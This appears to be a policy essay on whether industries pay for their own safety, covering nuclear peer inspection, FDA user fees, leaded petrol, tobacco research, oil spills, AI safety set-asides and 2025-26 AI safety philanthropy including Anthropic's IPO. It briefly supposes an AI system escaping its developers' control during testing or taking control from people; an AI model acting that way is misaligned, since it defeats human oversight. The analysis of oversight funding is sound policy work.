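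On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a safety valve stuck. The building contained nearly all the radiation and nobody died in the accident, but it helped stop the industry's expansion in the United States for more than three decades. A similar valve had stuck earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators worked out what was wrong in time. NEI Insight (1999), an industry newsletter, concedes that Three Mile Island might not have happened if utilities had routinely shared such lessons.

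A presidential commission called for the industry to police itself and for the government to regulate it more strictly. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. Hausman thought this institute helped to keep reactor owners careful. The utilities fund it according to how many reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors.

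As of 2010, INPO inspected each plant every two years, and the oil spill commission describes how it did so:

1. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. One third worked for INPO permanently, one third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone.
2. The team wrote a report and INPO gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that it should shut down.
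3. Once a year, INPO's president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot.
4. The industry's shared insurance company looked at the grades and charged safer plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

The people who understand a technology best can often earn more at the companies that use it than at a government agency. Peer inspection solves this problem. INPO matches industry pay and borrows engineers from plants like the one it is inspecting, and those engineers take what they learn back to their own plants. INPO then presents the results at the private meeting to people who can fire a plant manager or pay for repairs.

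Shared insurance gave utilities a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, but in 1979 they had more reason to fear that another accident would turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. A 1975 amendment to Price-Anderson required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at another plant cost more than that plant's own insurance would cover. The blogger Devanney argues that Price-Anderson had made nuclear plants the insurers of one another, and calls this a "suicide pact". But in 1979 the contribution was limited to $5 million per reactor, which a utility could survive.

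INPO also depended on the official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some staff were sleeping on the job. More visits and stern letters failed to fix the problems. The NRC ordered the plant to close in 1987, more than two years after the first report, and an INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs, and after that the industry took INPO seriously.

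Reactors seem to have become safer. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and by 2010 the industry's rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit.

Critics doubt that a body funded and run by the industry can be impartial. Utilities pay INPO for expert inspections, but it answers to a board made up mainly of their chief executives. It doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders can't check the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticized it for going too easy on some plants.

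The NRC now gets most of its money from the industry too, because a 1990 budget law required it to recover almost all its costs through fees. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by a group that monitors the government, accuses the NRC of leaving serious safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years. Most of that period came before the 1990 law, so the fees can't be the main explanation, and a regulator can be biased towards an industry even when taxpayers fund its work.

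AI labs would find INPO hard to copy. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their reactors without risking the loss of customers. A frontier lab that let another lab's engineers inspect it might give away valuable secrets. The oil spill commission raised the same concern about oil companies.

### Medicines

Factory-made medicines were widely used by the 1930s, but no American law required companies to test them for safety. In 1937 a company dissolved one of the new sulfa drugs in a sweet-tasting poison and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

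The next big change in the law is the clearest example in these four cases of a country learning from a disaster it had largely escaped. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and made approval depend on an explicit decision by the FDA.

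Neither law made the companies pay for reviews. Taxpayers alone funded the reviews until 1992, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors. By then the main complaint was that the FDA took too long. Patients with diseases such as AIDS wanted new treatments sooner, and companies wanted to start selling. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies agreed to pay for more reviewers and the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to nearly $2.4 million in 2016.

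The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Faster reviews can save lives. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites evidence that drugs given priority review offered a median health gain equal to about two months of healthy life per patient, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. It also cites a finding that priority drugs were twice as likely to need label changes after approval.

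The deadlines may have made some decisions worse. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, which had not happened before the deadlines existed. Once important drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

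Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about seven times as high for those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline as for those it approved at other times. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were about three times as high.

These ratios are based on few cases. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes an earlier study of 313 drugs by Carpenter's group. In that study, 14 of the 97 drugs approved just before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 7 of the other 216. FDA officials disputed the study. Drugs that take reviewers until the deadline may also be harder to judge, although the later study tried to adjust for differences between drugs.

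If the drugs approved just before the deadline really did do worse, the deadline is a more likely cause than the source of the money. Companies paid fees for both groups of drugs, so a general bias towards paying customers wouldn't explain the difference. But the companies got the deadlines in return for the fees, and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed them. The tax on airline tickets doesn't entitle the airline to a quicker inspection, so it creates less of this pressure.

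There is little sign that medicines as a whole became much more dangerous. Canada began charging drug companies for reviews in the mid-1990s. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that Canada eventually withdrew about 4% of the drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009, with no difference between earlier and later approvals. This is weak reassurance, because better monitoring and looser reviews could each change the number of withdrawals, and each could hide the other's effect.

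A regulator's dependence on industry fees also gives politicians a reason to stop funding it. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. If Congress gets used to fees covering that much, the FDA can't easily refuse the industry's terms when the fee program comes up for renewal every five years.

### How long it took

The dates for wide use in this table are rough judgments. The years in brackets count from the disaster.

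| Industry | Wide use | Disaster that led to action | Effective federal oversight | Lasting money from the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | About 1825 | 1830, Helen McGregor | 1852 (22 years) | None by 1860 |
| Airlines | About 1936 | 1956, Grand Canyon | 1958 (2 years) | 1970 (14 years) |
| Nuclear power | About 1970 | 1979, Three Mile Island | Regulator already existed | 1979 for INPO (under 1 year); 1990 for the NRC (11 years) |
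| Medicines | By the 1930s | 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide | 1938 (1 year) | 1992 (55 years) |

Histories like these are often read as showing that growth gave industries the money to pay for safety, and that disaster and compulsion led them to spend it. INPO fits this reading well. The utilities had been able to afford shared inspections for years, but they set them up only after an accident threatened the whole industry.

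Disasters explain regulators' new powers better than they explain the levies on industry. The powers usually came within a year or two of a disaster, but taxpayers funded the work for a long time afterwards. When Congress did turn to the industries for money, it had other reasons. The aviation taxes followed years of argument about who should pay for a costly system, the NRC's fees came from a law to reduce the budget deficit, and the drug companies paid fees in return for faster reviews. These cases suggest that an AI disaster might lead to more public spending on safety well before it led to a levy on AI companies.

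Growth also gave companies some of their motive to improve safety. Aviation companies asked for rules because they wanted more passengers, and steamboats became safer per mile well before the government inspected them properly. In both industries customers could easily see the danger, which isn't true of the worst risks from AI.

The delays would matter more with AI if it develops faster than these technologies did. Suppose the AI industry had its equivalent of the Grand Canyon collision in 2027 and followed the airlines' timetable. It would get a stronger regulator in 2029 and a steady source of industry money in 2041. Taxpayers could fund the regulator in the meantime, as they did with aviation, but only if politicians approved the money every year.

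These four industries are also a biased sample, because this section includes only industries that ended up with lasting safety institutions. They can show how such institutions arise, but estimating how often they do would require also counting industries that changed little after disasters and those whose safety bodies later declined.

Every disaster in the table also left almost everyone alive. The worst steamboat explosion before the 1838 law killed 151 people, and the rest of the country could debate it and pass a law. When that law failed, more people died and Congress wrote a better one. If an AI catastrophe killed most people or permanently took control away from them, nobody would be able to write better rules afterward.

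## Where industry funding failed, and where a share was fixed in advance

Steamboats, airlines, nuclear power and medicines all ended up with lasting safety bodies. Makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes also paid for research into the dangers of their products, but for decades that research mostly helped them keep selling.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stopped engines knocking. In 1924 it killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. Federal health officials held a hearing that May. A committee of experts then examined drivers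 and garage workers for a few months and found no good reason for a ban. It asked for longer studies, which the industry funded because the government didn't.

Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on the additive for the next four decades. He was medical director of the company that sold it and also ran a university laboratory funded by the industry. Kehoe found lead in people who had never handled the additive, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. These people included villagers in rural Mexico, who ate from lead-glazed pottery. He put the threshold for poisoning at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, whereas American health officials now follow up a child's exposure at 3.5.

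The industry's influence began with the choice of research questions. Kehoe mostly looked for obvious poisoning in adult men at work, but much of the harm turned out to be in children who didn't look ill. Companies could also control which results were published. When General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive, the bureau agreed to let the manufacturer approve the results before publication.

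The standard of proof mattered just as much, because Kehoe treated the additive as safe until critics could prove that it did harm. Suppose a pollutant raises the share of children with some illness from 10% to 12%. In a country with millions of children, that would be a disaster, but a study comparing 500 exposed children with 500 others would have only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A company could pay for six such studies and truthfully report that five found no significant difference.

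Most of the evidence that changed official policy came from people the industry didn't control. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that lead had built up enormously in the environment and in people, and that petrol was a major cause. In the early 1970s Herbert Needleman began documenting harm from low exposure, and in 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Needleman (2008) writes in *The Case of Deborah Rice* that toxicologists who find a risk in a valuable chemical now routinely face public attacks, accusations of misconduct or removal from government panels.

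Putting a respected institution between the industry and the research didn't guarantee independence. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a review of airborne lead from the National Research Council, several panel members and contributors had ties to oil and lead companies, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The EPA decided not to rely on the 1972 report, but the lead industry used it to tell the public there was nothing to worry about. The EPA ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, and the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning.

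### The tobacco industry's research council

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a large study confirmed the link in 1950. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies responded by founding the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that their public relations adviser, John Hill, had persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt. The committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943 for a similar purpose, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

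A funder can mislead people with honest research if it chooses the questions. In the 1990s Philip Morris argued that damp homes, infections and gas cookers could explain children's breathing problems. The Center for Indoor Air Research, another industry body, then paid for asthma research that played down the effect of smoke on families in inner-city housing, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. Damp does make asthma worse, but if a company pays for nine studies of damp and none of smoke, anyone who counts the studies will blame the damp.

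The companies also hid what they knew about how toxic and addictive their products were. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* concludes that their disinformation significantly delayed action on tobacco. A legal settlement closed the research council and two related bodies in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge barred the companies from recreating them.

An AI lab could produce a similar result without publishing anything false. It could pay for hundreds of studies of rude or biased answers, deny outsiders the access they need to test for deception, and then say that nobody had proved its models dangerous. Its safety budget would look generous, and most of the money might do some good.

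### Oil spills

Oil companies paid for hardly any research on cleaning up large spills. In 2010 a blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon rig released oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Cleanup crews used skimmers and floating barriers that had changed little since the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989.

Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling asked five oil companies what they had spent on this research since 1990. ExxonMobil reported about $60 million over 20 years, including work on containing leaks. That averages about $3 million a year, or 0.3% of the $1.05 billion the company spent on all research in 2009. Shell estimated $5 million a year, including contributions to outside bodies. ConocoPhillips and Chevron pointed mainly to the industry's shared response organisations, and BP didn't keep separate accounts. The staff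 said their data were incomplete but concluded that the companies' internal spending had been "minimal at best".

The industry created the Marine Spill Response Corporation, the largest of the shared organisations, after the Exxon Valdez spill and gave it $30 million to $35 million for five years of research. When the five years ended, the corporation closed the programme, saying it had achieved its objectives, and by 2010 it had no research budget. The value of its ships and equipment fell from about $325 million in 1990 to $113 million in 2008. Its chief executive had to ask a board drawn largely from the oil companies for his budget each year, and he told the commission's staff that he took care to ask for a reasonable amount.

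Companies had little reason to spend more on clean-up technology. Equipment for a huge spill has almost no market because it may sit unused for decades. The law also limited a company's liability for economic and environmental damage from an offshore facility to $75 million per spill. Drilling technology kept improving because it earned money every year, while clean-up technology did not improve.

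Government funding also fell short, because Congress earmarked a source of money for spill research but did not require anyone to spend it. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 allowed up to $28 million a year, which was meant to come from a special trust fund. But a budget law passed two months later capped each agency's total spending, so spill research had to compete with the agency's other work. Funding averaged about $10 million a year and never reached half of the permitted amount. The Coast Guard's part fell from $5.6 million in 1993 to $500,000 in 2007.

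Money and ideas came quickly after the disaster. One oil executive told the commission's staff that technology had advanced a decade in the four months of the response. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to build and run a system for capturing oil from a leaking well. The government then required access to such equipment for new deepwater drilling permits, which gave the companies a strong reason to finish the system.

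BP also committed up to $500 million over ten years to independent research on the spill's effects on the environment and public health, according to GoMRI's *Research Program Overview*. At $50 million a year, that was about five times what the government had been spending on spill research. The research was far more independent than the tobacco council's, but it came too late to help with the spill that prompted it.

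### A chemical industry promise with no penalties

The chemical industry took about five years to respond to the Bhopal disaster, and then it mostly asked companies to check themselves. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to take part, but companies chose their own targets, graded their own progress and didn't have to let anyone else check it. By the end of the 1990s the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

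King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the annual reports that American factories must send to the EPA, covering 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit. They counted a company as performing well if its facilities emitted less than that estimate, and as improving if their emissions fell relative to it.

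Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The study is better evidence that the programme didn't help its members than that it made them worse.

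The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the same years. Non-members sped up their cuts after 1990, possibly because the programme led the public and campaigners to watch companies outside it more closely. Some dirty companies may have joined to avoid that scrutiny, since membership made them look like everyone else.

King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which could rely on a government regulator with the power to shut a plant. They suggest that self-regulation needs penalties backed by outsiders who understand the industry. The chemical industry had begun to move that way by 2002, when it told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside checks. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business,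 says King later cited a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care to improve. Their research, which used public data, thus seems to have helped the programme in a way that its own members had not.

### The Human Genome Project's 5%

A *set-aside* is a fixed share of a technology's budget that its funders reserve in advance for studying its risks or social effects. It solves the oil industry's timing problem because the funding starts with the programme rather than after a disaster.

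The best-known example of a share fixed in advance comes from the Human Genome Project. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a reporter at a press conference that he would spend 3% to 5% of its budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Juengst, who ran the NIH part of the resulting ethics programme in its first years, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science* (1996) that Congress hadn't asked for this and was sceptical. One senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'".

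The share reached 5% in 1991, and in 1993 Congress made that the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, which paid for part of the project, added 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore criticised it for offering nothing. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace what happened to the money:

| Year | NIH spending on the programme |
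|---|---|
| 1990 | $1.57 million |
| 2016 | $18.9 million |
| 2020 | about $22 million |
| 2021 | about $23 million |

The programme began with a remark at a press conference. By 2023 the set-aside had reached $23.53 million, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), and in 2026 NHGRI (2026), the NIH institute for genome research, proposed renewing the grants with only minor changes. But a fixed share falls when the main budget does. Hutter's *Director's Update* (2026) reports that the institute received $663.2 million for 2026 and that the president asked for $620 million for 2027. If Congress agreed and the research grants fell in proportion, the set-aside would lose about $1.5 million, regardless of how many ethical problems genetics was causing.

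The money created a field that had barely existed. Researchers have produced thousands of books, articles and other works. Dolan and colleagues credit them with contributing to the 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to evidence the Supreme Court used when it limited gene patents. Their work also improved consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. Other people were working on the same problems, so the laws can't be credited to the programme alone, but these results are a good return on about 5% of one institute's research grants.

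Critics of the programme objected that its researchers had no power over the genome project itself. Juengst concedes that they could not really ask whether the project was worth doing, because they were funded on the assumption that it was. He argues that they could still be independent on other questions, because the programme gave grants to many outside scholars who set their own topics, and he thought it should continue to do so. One campaign group refused to apply for the money in order to protect its independence.

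The part of the programme that tried to shape policy directly had more difficulty. A joint working group of outside experts set up task forces on privacy and insurance. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for a book on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused his institute of interfering. Collins denied silencing the group but said it needed some limits because it wasn't a free-standing commission. After an outside review proposed restructuring the group, the remaining members resigned too. Dolan and colleagues note that other government committees later took over much of its policy work, though few were truly independent of the NIH.

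Andrews also reported that Watson had once said he "wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, and the programme achieved more than that, but nobody in it could have stopped an experiment. Many biologists of that generation had seen an alternative in the 1970s, when scientists paused some research on combining DNA from different species. The pause gave them time to consider the danger and didn't require a percentage of anyone's budget. Public alarm then led to a federal review process for such work.

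### Counting the safety share in nanotechnology

Governments copied the genome model. For example, Norway's nanotechnology programme reserved 2% to 5% of its money for ethical, legal and social research. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a joint programme of many federal agencies, also funded research on whether tiny engineered particles might harm people or the environment, but Congress didn't fix a share for that research.

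The initiative reported spending $37.7 million on such research in 2006, about 3% of its $1.3 billion total. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 119 projects behind that figure and found that 22 of them, with about 18% of the money, weren't mainly about these risks. Excluding those projects leaves about $31 million, or 2.4% of the total.

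A fixed legal minimum would have made this problem worse, because agencies that had to reach a percentage would have had a reason to relabel projects. The research also couldn't delay a product by itself. Delaying one was up to regulators such as the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration, which had to work out how laws written for ordinary chemicals applied to very small particles.

### A third of AI research budgets

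The best-known proposal for AI would fix a much larger share than any of these. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and their colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Science published the final version in May 2024.

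They described one third as comparable to what funders spent on making AI more capable, but didn't calculate the figure. They argued that bigger models would not by themselves solve problems such as honesty, oversight and detecting dangerous abilities. The one-third share also covers ethical use, so it is broader than safety work aimed at preventing serious harm.

No frontier lab is known to have adopted the target, and no major government has made it law. The nearest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023, before the proposal, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, so if the company's total grew fourfold, the same chips would make up only 5% of it. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024. In 2026 the AI Futures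 Project proposed a minimum share for safety research that companies would have to conduct openly.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) explains why a rule requiring labs to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count chips, and a cloud provider can usually see whether they are training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder, and a lab required to spend a third of its budget on safety could meet much of the requirement by counting RLHF as safety research.

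A minimum share also doesn't specify where the lab gets the extra computing power. In Gan's model, which uses the same 75% chance of catastrophe as his work on racing labs, it can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the next systems, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare but also makes customers wait longer for better AI. Taking it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged, but can still lower the chance of catastrophe to 51% under a plan in which they lose about two months' worth of services.

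Whether it is cheaper to take the safety budget from capability research or from paying customers depends partly on how the lab uses its chips. Gan finds that capability research should contribute to the safety budget once it takes more than about 64% of computing power, even if customers could use every chip the research later frees. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that was capability research, but the figure suggests that a lab could find a good deal of its safety budget without taking much from its customers.

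Gan's model also gives some support to fixing a share early. A regulator who commits to a constant share before knowing how well safety research will work loses little, unless that research also speeds up capabilities. But in the model, it is better to start with a larger safety share and reduce it later, because early knowledge lowers the danger of every system that follows. With a constant share of a growing budget, safety spending is instead smallest at the start. If a lab's research budget doubles every year for five years and a third of it always goes to safety, more than half of the total safety money is spent in the fifth year.

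Besides funding, Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to have deep access to models from the start of development, and governments to be ready to halt development when a system showed worrying abilities. The genome programme had neither power over its own project. It still did useful work because most of the harm it studied, such as discrimination by insurers, could be prevented by laws passed after the science was finished. But an AI system might escape its developers' control during testing, so even a well-funded researcher who finds the problem needs someone who can stop the test.

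## How much AI wealth has reached safety work

No law requires AI companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety, so many researchers outside those companies depend on donors. If AI growth pays for its own safety, a good part of the donated money should come from people and institutions that grew rich on AI. By November 2026, very little of it clearly came from them. Anthropic went public that month, creating enough charitable wealth to change this, but the people who hold that wealth haven't said how much they will give to AI safety.

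### Old fortunes and new ones

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. Another long-standing donor, Jaan Tallinn, helped build Skype and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Both fortunes are much older than the AI boom.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the small grant-making platform Manifund, lists what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and forecasts what they will give in 2026.

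| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund | No figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons, a pooled fund launched in 2026 | $0 | $45 million |
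| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |
| Total | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient and SFF supplied 78% of the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large funder whose money clearly comes from AI growth. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and would supply about 13% of the 2026 total if the forecast is right.

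The true share is probably higher, because some donors have money from both AI and other sources. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor. According to the Utah broadcaster KSL, a spokesperson told The New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Moskovitz's older wealth from Facebook may also depend partly on AI, because its parent company, Meta, is now one of the biggest investors in AI. Longview and the pooled funds combine money from many people, some of whom may have made theirs from AI.

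SFF's totals don't seem to follow AI share prices. The fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, while investors were pouring money into AI. It reached $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second funder and put $29 million into the main round. Tallinn's part of that round was $34 million, about the same as the fund's total for 2025. He also offered $10 million to Lightcone Commons and at least $5 million for a prize for getting frontier labs to inspect one another. His total giving has therefore probably risen, though much less than the value of AI companies.

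AI growth may have had more effect on how quickly donors spend old fortunes. Moskovitz and Tuna could have afforded a billion dollars for catastrophic risks in 2020, but the danger looked further away. The evidence for this attention route in the self-funding claim is better than the evidence for the wealth route. However, the attention route relies on a few people who were already worried about AI, and their fortunes don't automatically grow as fast as the industry.

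Expected AI donations can also lead existing donors to spend more before the new money arrives. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, to $1 billion. KSL reports that the increase reflected an expectation of much more future funding for that kind of work. A donor who thinks others will give later has less reason to save now. If the new donors then give less than expected, the existing donors will already have spent part of their reserves.

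AI companies have directly given modest amounts to outside safety researchers. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced a safety fund of just over $10 million. The fund named no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves both the fund and Nvidia's promise out of its totals.

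### Why the share may not have doubled

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. Safety philanthropy therefore equalled about 0.14% of their investment in 2025 and would equal about 0.26% in 2026. If those figures were comparable, safety philanthropy would be growing faster than the companies' investment, though from a very low base.

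The 2025 and 2026 figures aren't quite comparable, mainly because of Coefficient. Its $409 million for 2025 is the total of the grants two of its funds had recorded. Its $1 billion for 2026 is a budget for catastrophic risks in general, including some unrelated to AI. By November 2026 the same two funds had recorded about $287 million for the year. Manifund found three large grants missing from that record: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million.

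The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also uncertain, because the foundation hasn't published its AI safety grants. The result depends a lot on how these two funders are counted.

| How to count 2026 | Total | Share of the four companies' planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts as listed | $1.85 billion | 0.26% |
| With Coefficient's known grants instead of its $1 billion budget | $1.38 billion | 0.19% |
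| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | $1.13 billion | 0.16% |

The last figure is barely above the 0.14% for 2025. It is probably too low, since the year had two months left and Coefficient often adds grants to its database late. The 2025 figure may also be too low, because Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and building up the field, but its database lists $324 million for its entire AI fund.

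The smaller funders' figures are some evidence of a real increase. Funders other than Coefficient that had a positive figure for 2025 gave about $157 million that year and expected to give about $436 million in 2026. Their giving would nearly triple, while the four companies' investment grew by 77%. But Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare.

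Some money also appears twice. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, another of the thirteen. These overlaps are too small to explain the increase.

The investment total includes data centres for ordinary cloud services and leaves out researchers' salaries and the spending of other AI companies. The donation total leaves out safety spending by governments and by the labs themselves. These percentages are useful for comparing the two quantities over time, but they don't measure the share of the AI industry's spending that goes to safety.

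Even if the share rose, two years are too few to establish a trend, and donors may have responded to the danger rather than to new wealth. Safety spending almost certainly increased in absolute terms. It is less clear whether it increased relative to investment, and even less clear whether AI growth caused the increase.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and first sold shares to the public in November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

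Nearly all the cash from Anthropic's IPO went to the company, which expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Each of its seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, for about $280 million before tax and fees. Together they received almost $2 billion, slightly more than all thirteen funders were expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The company has a great deal to spend its share on, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

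The IPO could still produce far more charitable money than AI safety has ever received. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will serve public purposes under three separate promises.

The largest promise with a clear figure comes from Anthropic's founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. But the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders haven't settled when they will give, exactly how much, or to whom.

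Anthropic's founders won't lose control of the company by giving away their stock, because Founder LLC will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes. This removes a common reason for founders to keep their stock. Still, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The second promise is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced on October 18. It holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, which were worth roughly $74 billion on November 23. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

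This rule makes the fund grow faster than the company. If the baseline were the $1.5 trillion valuation, the fund would start with $75 billion. If Anthropic's value then rose by half to $2.25 trillion and the board added the extra shares, the fund would own 7% of the company, or about $158 billion, more than double its starting value.

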